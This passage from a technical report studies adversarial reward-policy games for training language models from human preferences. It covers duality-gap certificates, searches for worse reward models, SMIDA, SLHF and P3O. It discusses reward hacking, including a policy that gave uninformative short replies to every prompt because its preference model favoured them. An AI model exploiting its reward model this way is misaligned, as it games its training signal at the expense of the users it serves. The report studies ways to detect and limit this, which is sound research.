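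$$P(\pi_{\rm mm})\ \le\ f(\pi_{\rm mm},\hat r)\ \le\ \max_\pi f(\pi,\hat r).$$

Subtracting $P(\hat\pi)$ gives the *certificate*

$$e\ \le\ \Gamma(\hat\pi,\hat r)=\max_\pi f(\pi,\hat r)-\min_r f(\hat\pi,r).$$

The shortfall is at most the best value that any policy gets against the reward found, minus the worst value of the policy found. This bound needs no convexity and doesn't depend on how training produced the policy and reward. The same difference appears in work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), for example in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues, 2020), which follows previous papers in calling it the duality gap. It differs from the duality gap defined earlier in this report, which is a property of the game and not of one policy and reward.

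The two are related, however. Adding and subtracting the max-min and min-max values gives

$$\Gamma(\hat\pi,\hat r)=e+\text{duality gap}+\Big(\max_\pi f(\pi,\hat r)-\min_r\max_\pi f(\pi,r)\Big).$$

The last term is never negative, so the certificate can't fall below the duality gap, however good the policy is. In the three-response game without averages, the policy that always answers S is the max-min policy, so it has no shortfall. When it is paired with $r_1$, the best value against $r_1$ is 1 and the worst value of S is 0.2, so the certificate is 0.8, which equals the duality gap. Pairing it with $r_2$ also gives 0.8.

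At a reward-first solution the last term is zero, so the certificate equals the inner error, the same quantity $g$ that corrected PET's bound. For "always A" with $r_1$, the inner error is $1-(-1)=2$, and subtracting the duality gap of 0.8 gives the shortfall of 1.2. The gap is usually unknown in a real run, so the inner error is used as an upper bound on the shortfall. If the inner error is zero, the shortfall and the gap are also zero, and the pair is a saddle point.

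### Removing the slack with averages

We can use an average of several rewards for the upper bound even if no single network represents that average. Take rewards $r_1,\dots,r_k$ from the confidence set and weights $q_i$ that add up to 1. Since $P(\pi_{\rm mm})$ is at most $f(\pi_{\rm mm},r_i)$ for each $i$,

$$P(\pi_{\rm mm})\ \le\ \sum_i q_i f(\pi_{\rm mm},r_i)\ \le\ \max_\pi\sum_i q_i f(\pi,r_i).$$

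In the three-response game, no policy gets more than 0.2 against the even average of $r_1$ and $r_2$, so the certificate for S falls from 0.8 to 0. When policies are unrestricted and the reward set is compact, the minimax theorem for mixtures guarantees that some weighting of the rewards makes the certificate exact. If the payoff includes a data-fit loss, the bound must use the average of the individual rewards' losses. Using the loss of the averaged reward could make the bound too low, because that reward may not be in the class.

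Reward checkpoints from the run are natural candidates for the list, as long as each one still fits the comparisons. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies a game between two policies that answer in turn, and its appendix restates a standard result that supports using these checkpoints. If the payoff is concave in the maximizer's choice and convex in the minimizer's, the averaged iterates of descent–ascent at two speeds converge to the equilibrium. Reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes a number of gradient computations proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The result applies to averages of probabilities and rewards, so it doesn't justify averaging network weights.

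A run that cycles can still supply useful rewards. In the three-response game, the cycle of best replies visits $r_1$ and $r_2$ equally often, and the average of these two rewards makes the certificate tight, even though none of the policies in the cycle is good.

### Searching for worse rewards

For a real run, the procedure is:

1. Freeze the policy, then sample responses from it and from the reference.
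2. From many starting points, train reward models to lower the payoff while keeping their loss on the comparisons below $L_{\min}+\zeta$.
3. Select the reward with the lowest payoff, then measure that payoff again on fresh responses.
4. Bound the best value that any policy could get against a weighted average of the rewards found.
5. Subtract the payoff in step 3 from the bound in step 4.

Step 3 uses fresh responses because a large reward model can memorize the sampled responses and give low scores only to those. Its payoff on the original sample would then be lower than its real payoff against the policy.

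Starting the search only at $\hat r$ is not enough. Sidheekh and colleagues point out that gradient search doesn't move from a stationary point, so it gives a difference close to zero even if a player could do better elsewhere. They add random noise to the starting weights before optimizing. The noise lets the search leave a stationary point where a player could improve with a small change in weights, but at a local saddle the search still tends to return to where it started.

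The two-well payoff has this problem. The gradient is zero at $x=0$, and after any perturbation smaller than 1 in size, gradient descent returns to the shallow well. It reaches the reward that gives "always A" a value of $-26s$ only if it starts beyond the hill at $x=1$.

A useful set of starting points therefore includes reward models fitted from different random seeds, checkpoints from the run, and larger perturbations of $\hat r$. Sidheekh and colleagues say that earlier work took the worst opponent from saved checkpoints, and object that the run may never have reached the worst opponent. This objection applies less to checkpoints used as starting points, because the search can move away from them.

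Disagreement between reward models can also provide starting points in the search for a worse reward. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) train one policy to write answers and a second to find alternatives on which an ensemble of preference models disagrees. If models that fit equally well disagree strongly on a response, that response is a good place to start looking. Finding no disagreement is only weakly reassuring, because the models may all agree on the wrong preference, as Formenti and colleagues note.

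A search can prove that a run failed, because every reward it finds in the confidence set gives an upper bound on $P(\hat\pi)$. The reference policy's pessimistic value is exactly 0, so if the policy class contains the reference and one of these rewards gives $\hat\pi$ a payoff of −0.3, the shortfall is at least 0.3.

The search can't prove that a run succeeded. If 50 searches find no reward worse than $\hat r$, the worst reward may still be in a basin that none of them reached, and finding the exact minimum is NP-hard in general. It helps to run the same search on a policy that is known to exploit its reward model, such as one trained for a long time against an ordinary reward without a KL penalty. If the search finds no inner error there either, then finding none on $\hat\pi$ is little evidence that $\hat\pi$ has none. In the GAN experiments of Sidheekh and colleagues, the estimated difference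 was sometimes slightly negative. The true difference can't be negative, so the estimate was wrong in those cases.

The slack $\zeta$ affects the result as much as the quality of the search does. In the theorems, it depends on the complexity of the reward class, which nobody can usefully compute for a large network. It is therefore better to repeat the search at several values of $\zeta$ and report the lowest payoff at each, to show how quickly the bound worsens as the set grows.

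### Bounding the best achievable value

The other half of the certificate looks harder, because it involves a maximum over all policies. With a KL penalty of weight $\tau$, however, the closed form that Liu and colleagues use in RPO gives this maximum. Let $\bar r=\sum_i q_i r_i$ be the averaged reward. For a payoff without a data-fit loss, no policy can get more than

$$U(q)=\tau\,\mathbb E_x\big[\log Z_{\bar r}(x)\big]-J(\pi_{\rm ref};\bar r),$$

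where $Z_{\bar r}(x)$ is the earlier normalizer $Z_r$ for the averaged reward and the prompt $x$. The policy's side has to include the same penalty, so the certificate becomes $U(q)-\big[P(\hat\pi)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_0)\big]$.

$U$ is convex in the weights $q$, so finding the best weights for a few dozen rewards is easy once there are samples. In the three-response game with $\pi_0$ uniform and $\tau=0.1$, $U$ is 0.890 for $r_1$ alone and 0.114 for the even average. The KL-regularized solution answers S about 79% of the time and has a penalized worst case of 0.114, so its certificate is 0.776 with $r_1$ alone and 0 with the even average.

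The formula is also useful for runs without a penalty. A policy whose KL divergence from $\pi_0$ is at most $\kappa$ has a pessimistic value of at most $U(q)+\tau\kappa$. This holds for every positive $\tau$, so one can choose the $\tau$ that gives the lowest bound. This bound limits the trained policy's shortfall relative to policies within that divergence, but not relative to policies further from $\pi_0$.

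Estimating $Z$ from samples is the weak point. Suppose the initial model gives one response to some prompt with probability one in a million, and this response has reward 5 while all others have reward 0. At $\tau=0.1$, the true value of $\tau\log Z$ is 3.62. A sample of 10,000 responses misses the rare one 99% of the time, and the estimate is then 0.

If rewards can't exceed 5, there is a safer bound. With 95% confidence, the responses that score higher than all $n$ sampled responses have a total probability of at most about $3/n$. Assuming they all get the maximum reward gives an upper bound of 4.19 in this example, which is hardly better than 5. At $\tau=1$ the same calculation gives 0.04, compared with a true value of 0.00015. As a rough rule, the bound is informative only if the maximum reward divided by $\tau$ is well below $\log n$.

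Training a new policy against $\bar r$ and sampling from it finds rare high-reward responses much more often. Reweighting each response by its probability under $\pi_0$ then gives an estimate of $\log Z$ that is still too low on average.

| Approximation | Direction of its error | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest payoff found, used as $P(\hat\pi)$ | Too high | Too small |
| $\log Z$ estimated from samples | Too low on average | Too small on average |
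| Value of a trained reply, used as the best value | Too low | Too small |
| Maximum over all policies, when the network can represent only some | Too high | Too large |
| One reward, or badly chosen weights | Too high | Too large |

The last two errors are safe because the certificate still bounds the shortfall, but the first three can make a bad run look good. A small measured certificate is therefore evidence of a small shortfall only to the extent that the search and the sampling were thorough.

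### Repeating the measurement on a synthetic task

To detect some of these errors, one can choose a true reward function, generate comparisons from it with the Bradley–Terry model, and run the same training and search without giving either access to that function.

Afterwards, the first check is whether the true reward fits within the slack $\zeta$. If it doesn't, $\zeta$ is too small and the reported bound is unjustified. If it fits but the policy's true improvement is below the reported bound, the search must have missed at least one worse reward, namely the true one. An improvement above the bound is less informative, since another reward in the confidence set may be much worse for the policy than the true one.

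*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses a known "gold" reward in this way to evaluate Adv-RM, a method that adds adversarial responses to the reward model's training data. In the synthetic setup, policies trained with Adv-RM reached a higher gold reward with little reward hacking. The best policy improved only slightly, and most of the benefit was that policies degraded more slowly under further training. The gold reward measures true performance directly, but it doesn't determine a policy's pessimistic value on its own.

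A smaller task allows an exact comparison. With a few hundred possible responses and a fixed list of reward models, the max-min policy solves a linear program:

$$\max_{\pi,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_y\pi(y)\,r_i(y)-J(\pi_{\rm ref};r_i)\ \ge\ t\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The optimal $t$ is the max-min value. Any standard solver also returns the multipliers on the constraints, which are the weights $q_i$ that make the certificate tight. One can then train a neural policy against the same list, using the update schedule from the real run, and measure its shortfall exactly. This tests only the policy's side of training. Testing the search for worse rewards as well requires a reward network and a task small enough for an exhaustive search over that network's weights.

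The result may not hold for a large model, where the reward network has more wells and the policy has more responses to exploit. But if a schedule leaves a large shortfall on 300 responses, we have little reason to expect a small shortfall on a language model.

### Published measurements

A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that compares a trained language-model policy with an exact max-min policy for a preference confidence set, or that reports a trained policy's worst-case value after a neural reward model is optimized again. Gupta et al. and Xu et al. report judge win rates instead.

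Liu, Sun and Zheng come closest to measuring the shortfall by reporting worst-case returns for their correlation-based reward set. They also sample 1,000 linear rewards at each correlation level and report the average and spread of each policy's returns. Max-Min has the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations in Traffic and Pandemic.

The average return over random rewards is a poor guide to the worst return, especially when the reward has many parameters. Suppose a policy's return is a linear function of a reward direction in 100 dimensions, with a worst value of −1. Even the lowest return among 1,000 random directions is typically about −0.32, only a third of the way to the worst case. Following the gradient would find the worst case easily.

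Formenti and colleagues come close in theory. They prove that when both players have a KL penalty, their game between two policies has a unique equilibrium in closed form, and that their tabular algorithm converges to it. Their payoff is the disagreement within an ensemble, so a result in that game isn't a pessimistic value. One could adapt the formula to a player that chooses from a finite list of rewards, and use the exact solution to test training code. But the second player in their game sees the response before choosing, while the adversary in the reward–policy game sees only the policy. In the three-response game, an adversary that saw the response would use $r_2$ whenever it is A and $r_1$ whenever it is B. The even mixture of A and B would then have a worst case of −1 instead of 0.

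## Changing the game so that its local solutions are global

If restarts of the reward search keep finding worse rewards, or the certificate stays large, more steps of the same training may not help. One can instead change the game so that any point where training settles is a global solution. The main ways are to penalize both players, let the policy reply to an average of several rewards, and limit the reward model to a convex family. All of them change which policy counts as the solution, so one should still measure the shortfall in the original game.

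### Penalties on both players

A KL penalty makes the payoff strongly concave in the policy's probabilities, so it curves downward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. A suitable penalty on the reward makes the payoff strongly convex in the reward. With both penalties, each player has exactly one best reply, and the game has exactly one saddle point. The penalties also allow *last-iterate convergence*, in which the current policy and reward approach the saddle point, not just their averages over the run.

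With the payoff $xy$, descent–ascent spirals outwards at any step size. If we add $0.05x^2-0.05y^2$, steps of size 0.1 reduce the squared distance from the saddle by about 1% per round. Even with the best step size, getting ten times closer to the saddle takes about 460 rounds. If the added terms are a tenth as large, it takes about 46,000 rounds.

Stronger penalties therefore speed up convergence, but they also move the solution. Let $\tau$ be the weight of the policy's KL penalty and $\tau_r$ the weight of a reward penalty that lies between 0 and $D_{\max}$. The penalties lower the score of the max-min policy by at most $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm mm}\|\pi_0)$ and raise the score of the new solution $\pi_\tau$ by at most $\tau_rD_{\max}$. Since $\pi_\tau$ has the highest penalized score,

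$$P(\pi_{\rm mm})-P(\pi_\tau)\ \le\ \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm mm}\|\pi_0)+\tau_rD_{\max}.$$

In the three-response game with averages, the bound is 0.18 and the actual shortfall is 0.04 when both weights are 0.1 and each penalty is measured from an even mixture. For a language model, the bound's first term can be much larger. If the max-min policy were as far from $\pi_0$ as the unpenalized PPO policy of Xu and colleagues was from its reference (a KL divergence of 114), the bound would be more than 11 at a weight of 0.1.

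Penalizing only the policy doesn't replace the adversary. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that methods that keep the policy close to the initial model, including DPO, can still learn a poor policy because sampling errors make a rarely compared response look good.

For a neural reward model, the obvious penalty is on the distance between its weights and their starting values. A large enough penalty makes the payoff convex, but it can do so by penalizing the worst rewards so heavily that training no longer selects them. In the quartic game with its KL penalty and the added $0.2z^3$, the only stationary point has a shortfall of about 0.27. Adding a penalty of $0.6z^2$ makes the payoff strongly convex in $z$, and the stationary point becomes a global saddle. Training now converges and the point passes every test, but the policy and its shortfall in the original game are unchanged. A fair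 check is to search again for worse rewards with the $0.6z^2$ penalty removed.

### Stackelberg Mirror Descent-Ascent

Formenti and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for their game, in which two policies compete over an ensemble's disagreement. The policy that writes the first response, $y$, is called the Leader, and the one that replies to it with $y'$ is the Follower. The Leader minimizes the disagreement $u(y,y')$ and the Follower maximizes it, each with a KL penalty towards its own reference policy. The unique equilibrium is

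$$\omega^*(y'\mid y)\propto\omega_{\rm ref}(y'\mid y)\,e^{u(y,y')/\tau_F},\qquad \pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,e^{-V(y)/\tau_L},$$

where $V(y)=\tau_F\log\sum_{y'}\omega_{\rm ref}(y'\mid y)\,e^{u(y,y')/\tau_F}$ is the most the Follower can get, after its penalty, when it replies to $y$.

Their algorithm, Stackelberg Mirror Descent-Ascent (SMIDA), moves each policy part of the way back to its reference and then raises the probability of responses that did well for that player. The theorem requires step sizes $\eta_L$ and $\eta_F$ with $\eta_L\tau_L<\eta_F\tau_F\le1$, so the Follower adapts faster. Each round, the Follower's error falls to $1-\eta_F\tau_F$ times its previous value, and the Leader's eventually falls to $1-\eta_L\tau_L$ times its previous value. For example, with payoffs between 0 and 1, both penalty weights at 0.0005, $\eta_L\tau_L=0.1$ and $\eta_F\tau_F=0.25$, the theorem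 guarantees that the Leader's KL divergence from equilibrium is below 0.01 after 121 rounds.

This holds for the tabular version, which stores a separate probability for every response. The neural version, Deep-SMIDA, has no such theorem. In preliminary experiments its training was often unstable, and ordinary learning-rate warm-up did not fix this. Formenti and colleagues therefore started both players at the same learning rate and raised the Follower's to 2.5 times the Leader's over 50 steps.

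They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models against an ensemble of five preference models. A larger language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, acted as the source of true preferences.

| On new prompts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean variance of the ensemble's predictions | 0.0051 | 0.0139 |
| Comparisons above the disagreement threshold | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Comparisons above the threshold where the ensemble is wrong | 4.4% | 9.6% |
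| All comparisons where the ensemble is wrong | 34.3% | 19.4% |

Training more than doubled the share of errors that disagreement reveals, but the ensemble made fewer errors overall on the new comparisons. The Leader's responses were also about as good as those of policies trained to be preferred. The Leader won 54.9% of comparisons against a policy from Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains a policy to win comparisons against other policies. These results suggest the game is useful for finding comparisons to label, but they don't show how close the neural policies came to the equilibrium.

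### Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (SLHF) uses the same order of play, but the payoff is the probability that the Leader's response beats the Follower's under a fixed preference model. This game also has a unique equilibrium when both players have KL penalties. The earlier averaging result does not establish whether the last iterate converges, but SLHF is a special case of the game that Formenti and colleagues study, so their theorem settles this question for the tabular version.

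In the main experiment, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the preference model favored the Follower's responses over the base model's 80% of the time. It favored them over the Leader responses that they were meant to improve 60.5% of the time. Giving the Follower's part of the loss more weight helped only up to a point:

| Weight on the Follower's loss | Leader's win rate against the base model | Follower's win rate |
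|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.1% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 71.0% | 78.3% |

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a weight of 1 gave the highest Leader and Follower scores, about 85% each. But the model answered every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details. The fixed preference model rewarded short and simple answers, and neither player could correct it. Converging to the equilibrium of such a game would not prevent this failure.

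The SMIDA theorem doesn't carry over directly to the reward–policy game, where the opponent is a reward model. The payoff must also be convex on the reward side, which a neural reward model doesn't guarantee. The proof also relies on the Follower seeing the response, because its best reply then doesn't depend on the Leader's policy and the Follower converges whatever the Leader does. A reward adversary has to respond to the whole policy, which keeps changing.

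Two-sided penalties are still easy to use when the adversary chooses from a list of $k$ trained rewards. Let $v_i(\pi)$ be the policy's expected reward relative to the reference under reward $i$. If the adversary mixes the rewards and pays $\tau_r$ times the KL divergence from an even mixture, its best reply leaves the policy with

$$-\tau_r\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{-v_i(\pi)/\tau_r}\Big).$$

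This is a smooth version of the minimum and exceeds it by at most $\tau_r\log k$, which is 0.08 for five rewards and $\tau_r=0.05$. It is concave in the policy's probabilities. Training then maximizes a single function that has no kinks where rewards tie, and there is no adversary to update by gradient steps.

### Replying to the average reward

Averaging can prevent a cycle even without penalties. In *fictitious play*, a method for solving games, each player replies to the average of the other's past choices. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that both players' averages approach optimal play in every finite zero-sum game.

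In the three-response game, fictitious play starts like the earlier cycle of best replies: A is the best reply to $r_1$, and $r_2$ is the worst reward for A. But the policy then faces the even average of $r_1$ and $r_2$, and its best reply is S. If the policy breaks ties in favor of S and the reward player keeps its last choice when rewards tie, the policy gives S 960 times, A 19 times and B 21 times over the first 1,000 rounds. A policy that gives the three responses in these proportions has a pessimistic value of 0.19, only 0.01 below the best possible. The policy from a single round can still be bad, as in rounds 676 to 679, when it gives B, whose pessimistic value is −1.

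The reward player's average approximates its part of a *mixed equilibrium*, in which at least one player chooses at random among several options. Expected reward is linear in the reward function, so training on the averaged score is equivalent to facing a randomly chosen reward. The policy may also have to randomize. Without S, for example, the only max-min policy gives A and B equally often. This can be a problem for an application that needs the same answer every time, but not for a language model that samples its responses.

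Mixing responses helps only against an opponent that doesn't see the response, such as the reward adversary. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with three groups of people who rank three responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. If the groups make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, the equilibrium of simultaneous play gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The SLHF Leader always answers A, because the Follower sees the Leader's response and can pick the one that beats it.

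### Averaging outputs instead of weights

Fictitious play averages the reward models' scores, which requires running every model on each response. Averaging the models' weights instead takes less compute but can give a completely different reward. Suppose a small network computes $r(y)=v\,u\,y$ from a single feature $y$ and two weights, $u$ and $v$. The settings $u=v=1$ and $u=v=-1$ both give $r(y)=y$, so their average score is also $y$, but averaging their weights gives $u=v=0$, and every response scores zero. The two averages agree when the models share frozen lower layers and differ only in a linear last layer.

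The same applies to policies. To run an average of several checkpoints, one picks a checkpoint at random for each prompt. Because the pessimistic value is concave in the response probabilities, the mixture's pessimistic value is at least the average of its members' values. One can then train a single model to imitate the mixture, but one must measure that model's pessimistic value separately.

An ensemble takes more compute than a single model and sometimes leaves less data for each model. Each step of Deep-SMIDA compares 64 pairs of responses, so five preference models make 320 evaluations. Formenti and colleagues also trained each model on its own fifth of the training data, about 10,000 comparisons. Individual models agreed with the source of true preferences on 74.1% to 75.2% of held-out comparisons, and the average prediction agreed on 75.7%. The ensemble's main benefit was therefore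 that disagreement among its models showed which predictions were less reliable. The ensemble was 92.0% accurate on the tenth of comparisons where its models disagreed least and 59.4% accurate on the tenth where they disagreed most.

A list of five rewards is also much smaller than the confidence set, so a policy can be max-min against the list and still do badly under another reward that fits the data. To reduce this risk, one can search for a reward under which the policy does worse, add it to the list, solve the game again and repeat. The remedy has worked if the certificate, computed with the best weighted average of the rewards, is small and further searches find no reward under which the policy does much worse.

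Some ensembles avoid adversarial training, and with it the problem of two networks that fail to converge together. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, train several policies on separate parts of the comparisons with a loss similar to DPO, then combine them using a worst-case rule that favors agreement. In the tabular setting, their guarantee needs the data to cover only a single comparator policy, as in the max-min theorems, but they provide no guarantee for neural policies.

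### A convex family of rewards

Training only a linear layer on frozen features makes the reward class convex, so no separate ensemble is needed to close the duality gap. Every local minimum of the reward step is also global, and the last-layer confidence region described earlier gives a formula for the worst reward.

The main cost is that the true reward may lie outside the family. Let $\tilde r$ be a reward in the restricted confidence set that differs from the true reward by at most $\varepsilon$ on every response, after shifting by a constant. If we repeat the original derivation with $\tilde r$ as the truth, switching back to $r^\star$ changes the difference between two policies' values by at most $2\varepsilon$. The guarantee becomes

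$$J(\hat\pi;r^\star)\ \ge\ J(\pi;r^\star)-\widetilde W(\pi)-e-2\varepsilon,$$

where $\widetilde W$ is the width measured from $\tilde r$. Neither a perfect optimizer nor more comparisons remove the last term.

This error can recreate the problem that pessimism is meant to solve. In the toy example with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 for a, b and c, suppose the frozen features represent a and c identically, so every reward in the family gives them the same score. Because a beats b in the comparisons, the adversary can't give a a low score, and so can't give c one either. Both get a pessimistic value of 0.2. A policy that always answers c then looks optimal, but its true value is 0.75 below the reference.

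The restricted family may be too small if the linear model predicts held-out comparisons clearly worse than a fully trained one. Equal accuracy is less informative, because the features may fail only on responses that nobody compared. A stronger test is to freeze the final policy and train all layers of a reward model against it. If this training reaches a much lower payoff at the same data-fit loss, the restricted family was too small. Concatenating the features of several reward models and training one linear layer on top enlarges the family while keeping it convex. The enlarged family contains every weighted average of the original rewards.

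### P3O and PRPO

Gupta and colleagues change the game by restricting the opponent instead of the reward class. They work with a preference function $p(y,y')$, the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, which needn't come from a reward and may contain cycles. The policy competes against an opponent policy, and an adversary picks the worst preference function that fits the data:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\pi'}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P}\ p(\pi,\pi').$$

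(The full version adds a KL penalty for each policy.)

If the opponent is unrestricted, the max-min policy can often give a response even though the data contain no evidence that it is any good. Suppose $y_1$ always beats $y_2$, and nobody has compared $y_3$ with anything. The opponent can choose $y_3$ and assume that it beats both of the others, so the policy can protect itself only by answering $y_3$ too. The max-min policy gives $y_3$ half the time.

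This game also has a duality gap. The max-min policy wins 25% of the time in the worst case. If the opponent and the preference function commit first, the policy can copy the opponent and win 50% of the time.

To fix the problem, Gupta and colleagues limit the opponent to policies that the data cover. In the example, it can then use only $y_1$ and $y_2$, the policy always answers $y_1$, and both orders have a value of 50%. They call the general solution the *restricted pessimistic Nash* policy, although its formula is a policy-first max-min problem. They prove that people prefer it to any covered policy with probability at least

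$$\tfrac12-2\sqrt{C\varepsilon}.$$

In this bound, $\varepsilon$ limits the average disagreement between plausible preference functions on pairs drawn from the same distribution as the data, and $C$ measures how far the covered policies may depart from the data. The bound is positive only if $C\varepsilon$ is below 1/16.

Their practical algorithm, Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization (P3O), replaces this problem with an easier one in three steps:

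1. A KL penalty that draws the opponent towards the data replaces the coverage restriction.
2. A simpler upper bound replaces the opponent's exact best reply. An average of past policies, with more weight on recent ones, then serves as the opponent.
3. A penalty for departing from the fitted preference model replaces the set $\mathcal P$.

The second step weakens the pessimism, because an upper bound can make the policy's worst case look better than it is. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that maximizing the bound isn't the same as maximizing the original objective. The first step has an adjustable weight $\alpha$, which is 0 in the version called simply P3O. This removes the extra pull towards the data and leaves only a KL penalty towards the reference policy, so the theorem about covered opponents doesn't apply to that version.

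The experiments also compare P3O and its simpler version for reward models, PRPO, with Nash-EMA. This is the most useful comparison because Nash-EMA also trains against a preference model and an average of past policies, but without pessimism. On summarization, the Gemini judge preferred the summaries from P3O and PRPO. On the helpful-assistant task, Nash-EMA had a similar win rate but wrote much longer and more idiosyncratic responses. These results are reasonable evidence that the adversarial preference model reduces exploitation.

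### Choosing a remedy

The table matches each remedy to the symptom it addresses. The checks use the original game, without any penalty or restriction the remedy added.

| Symptom | Remedy | Main cost | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run spirals around a saddle point even with small steps | Penalize both players | The solution moves towards the starting models | The run settles, and its policy has a higher pessimistic value than the earlier checkpoints |
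| The policy alternates between replies to the same few rewards | Average the rewards' scores | Every reward model must score every response | The certificate for the averaged reward shrinks |
| New searches find much worse rewards that fit the data | Add these rewards to a list and solve again | More compute with each addition | Further searches find little improvement |
| The payoff curves clearly downward in the reward weights | Train only a linear layer on frozen features | The true reward may lie outside the family | A fully trainable reward model finds nothing much worse |
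| A linear reward model fits held-out comparisons poorly | Join features from several models | A larger model and a wider confidence set | The difference in held-out loss disappears |
| The policy exploits comparisons with responses outside the data | Restrict the opponent to covered responses | No guarantee against uncovered policies | The policy no longer favors responses that nobody compared |
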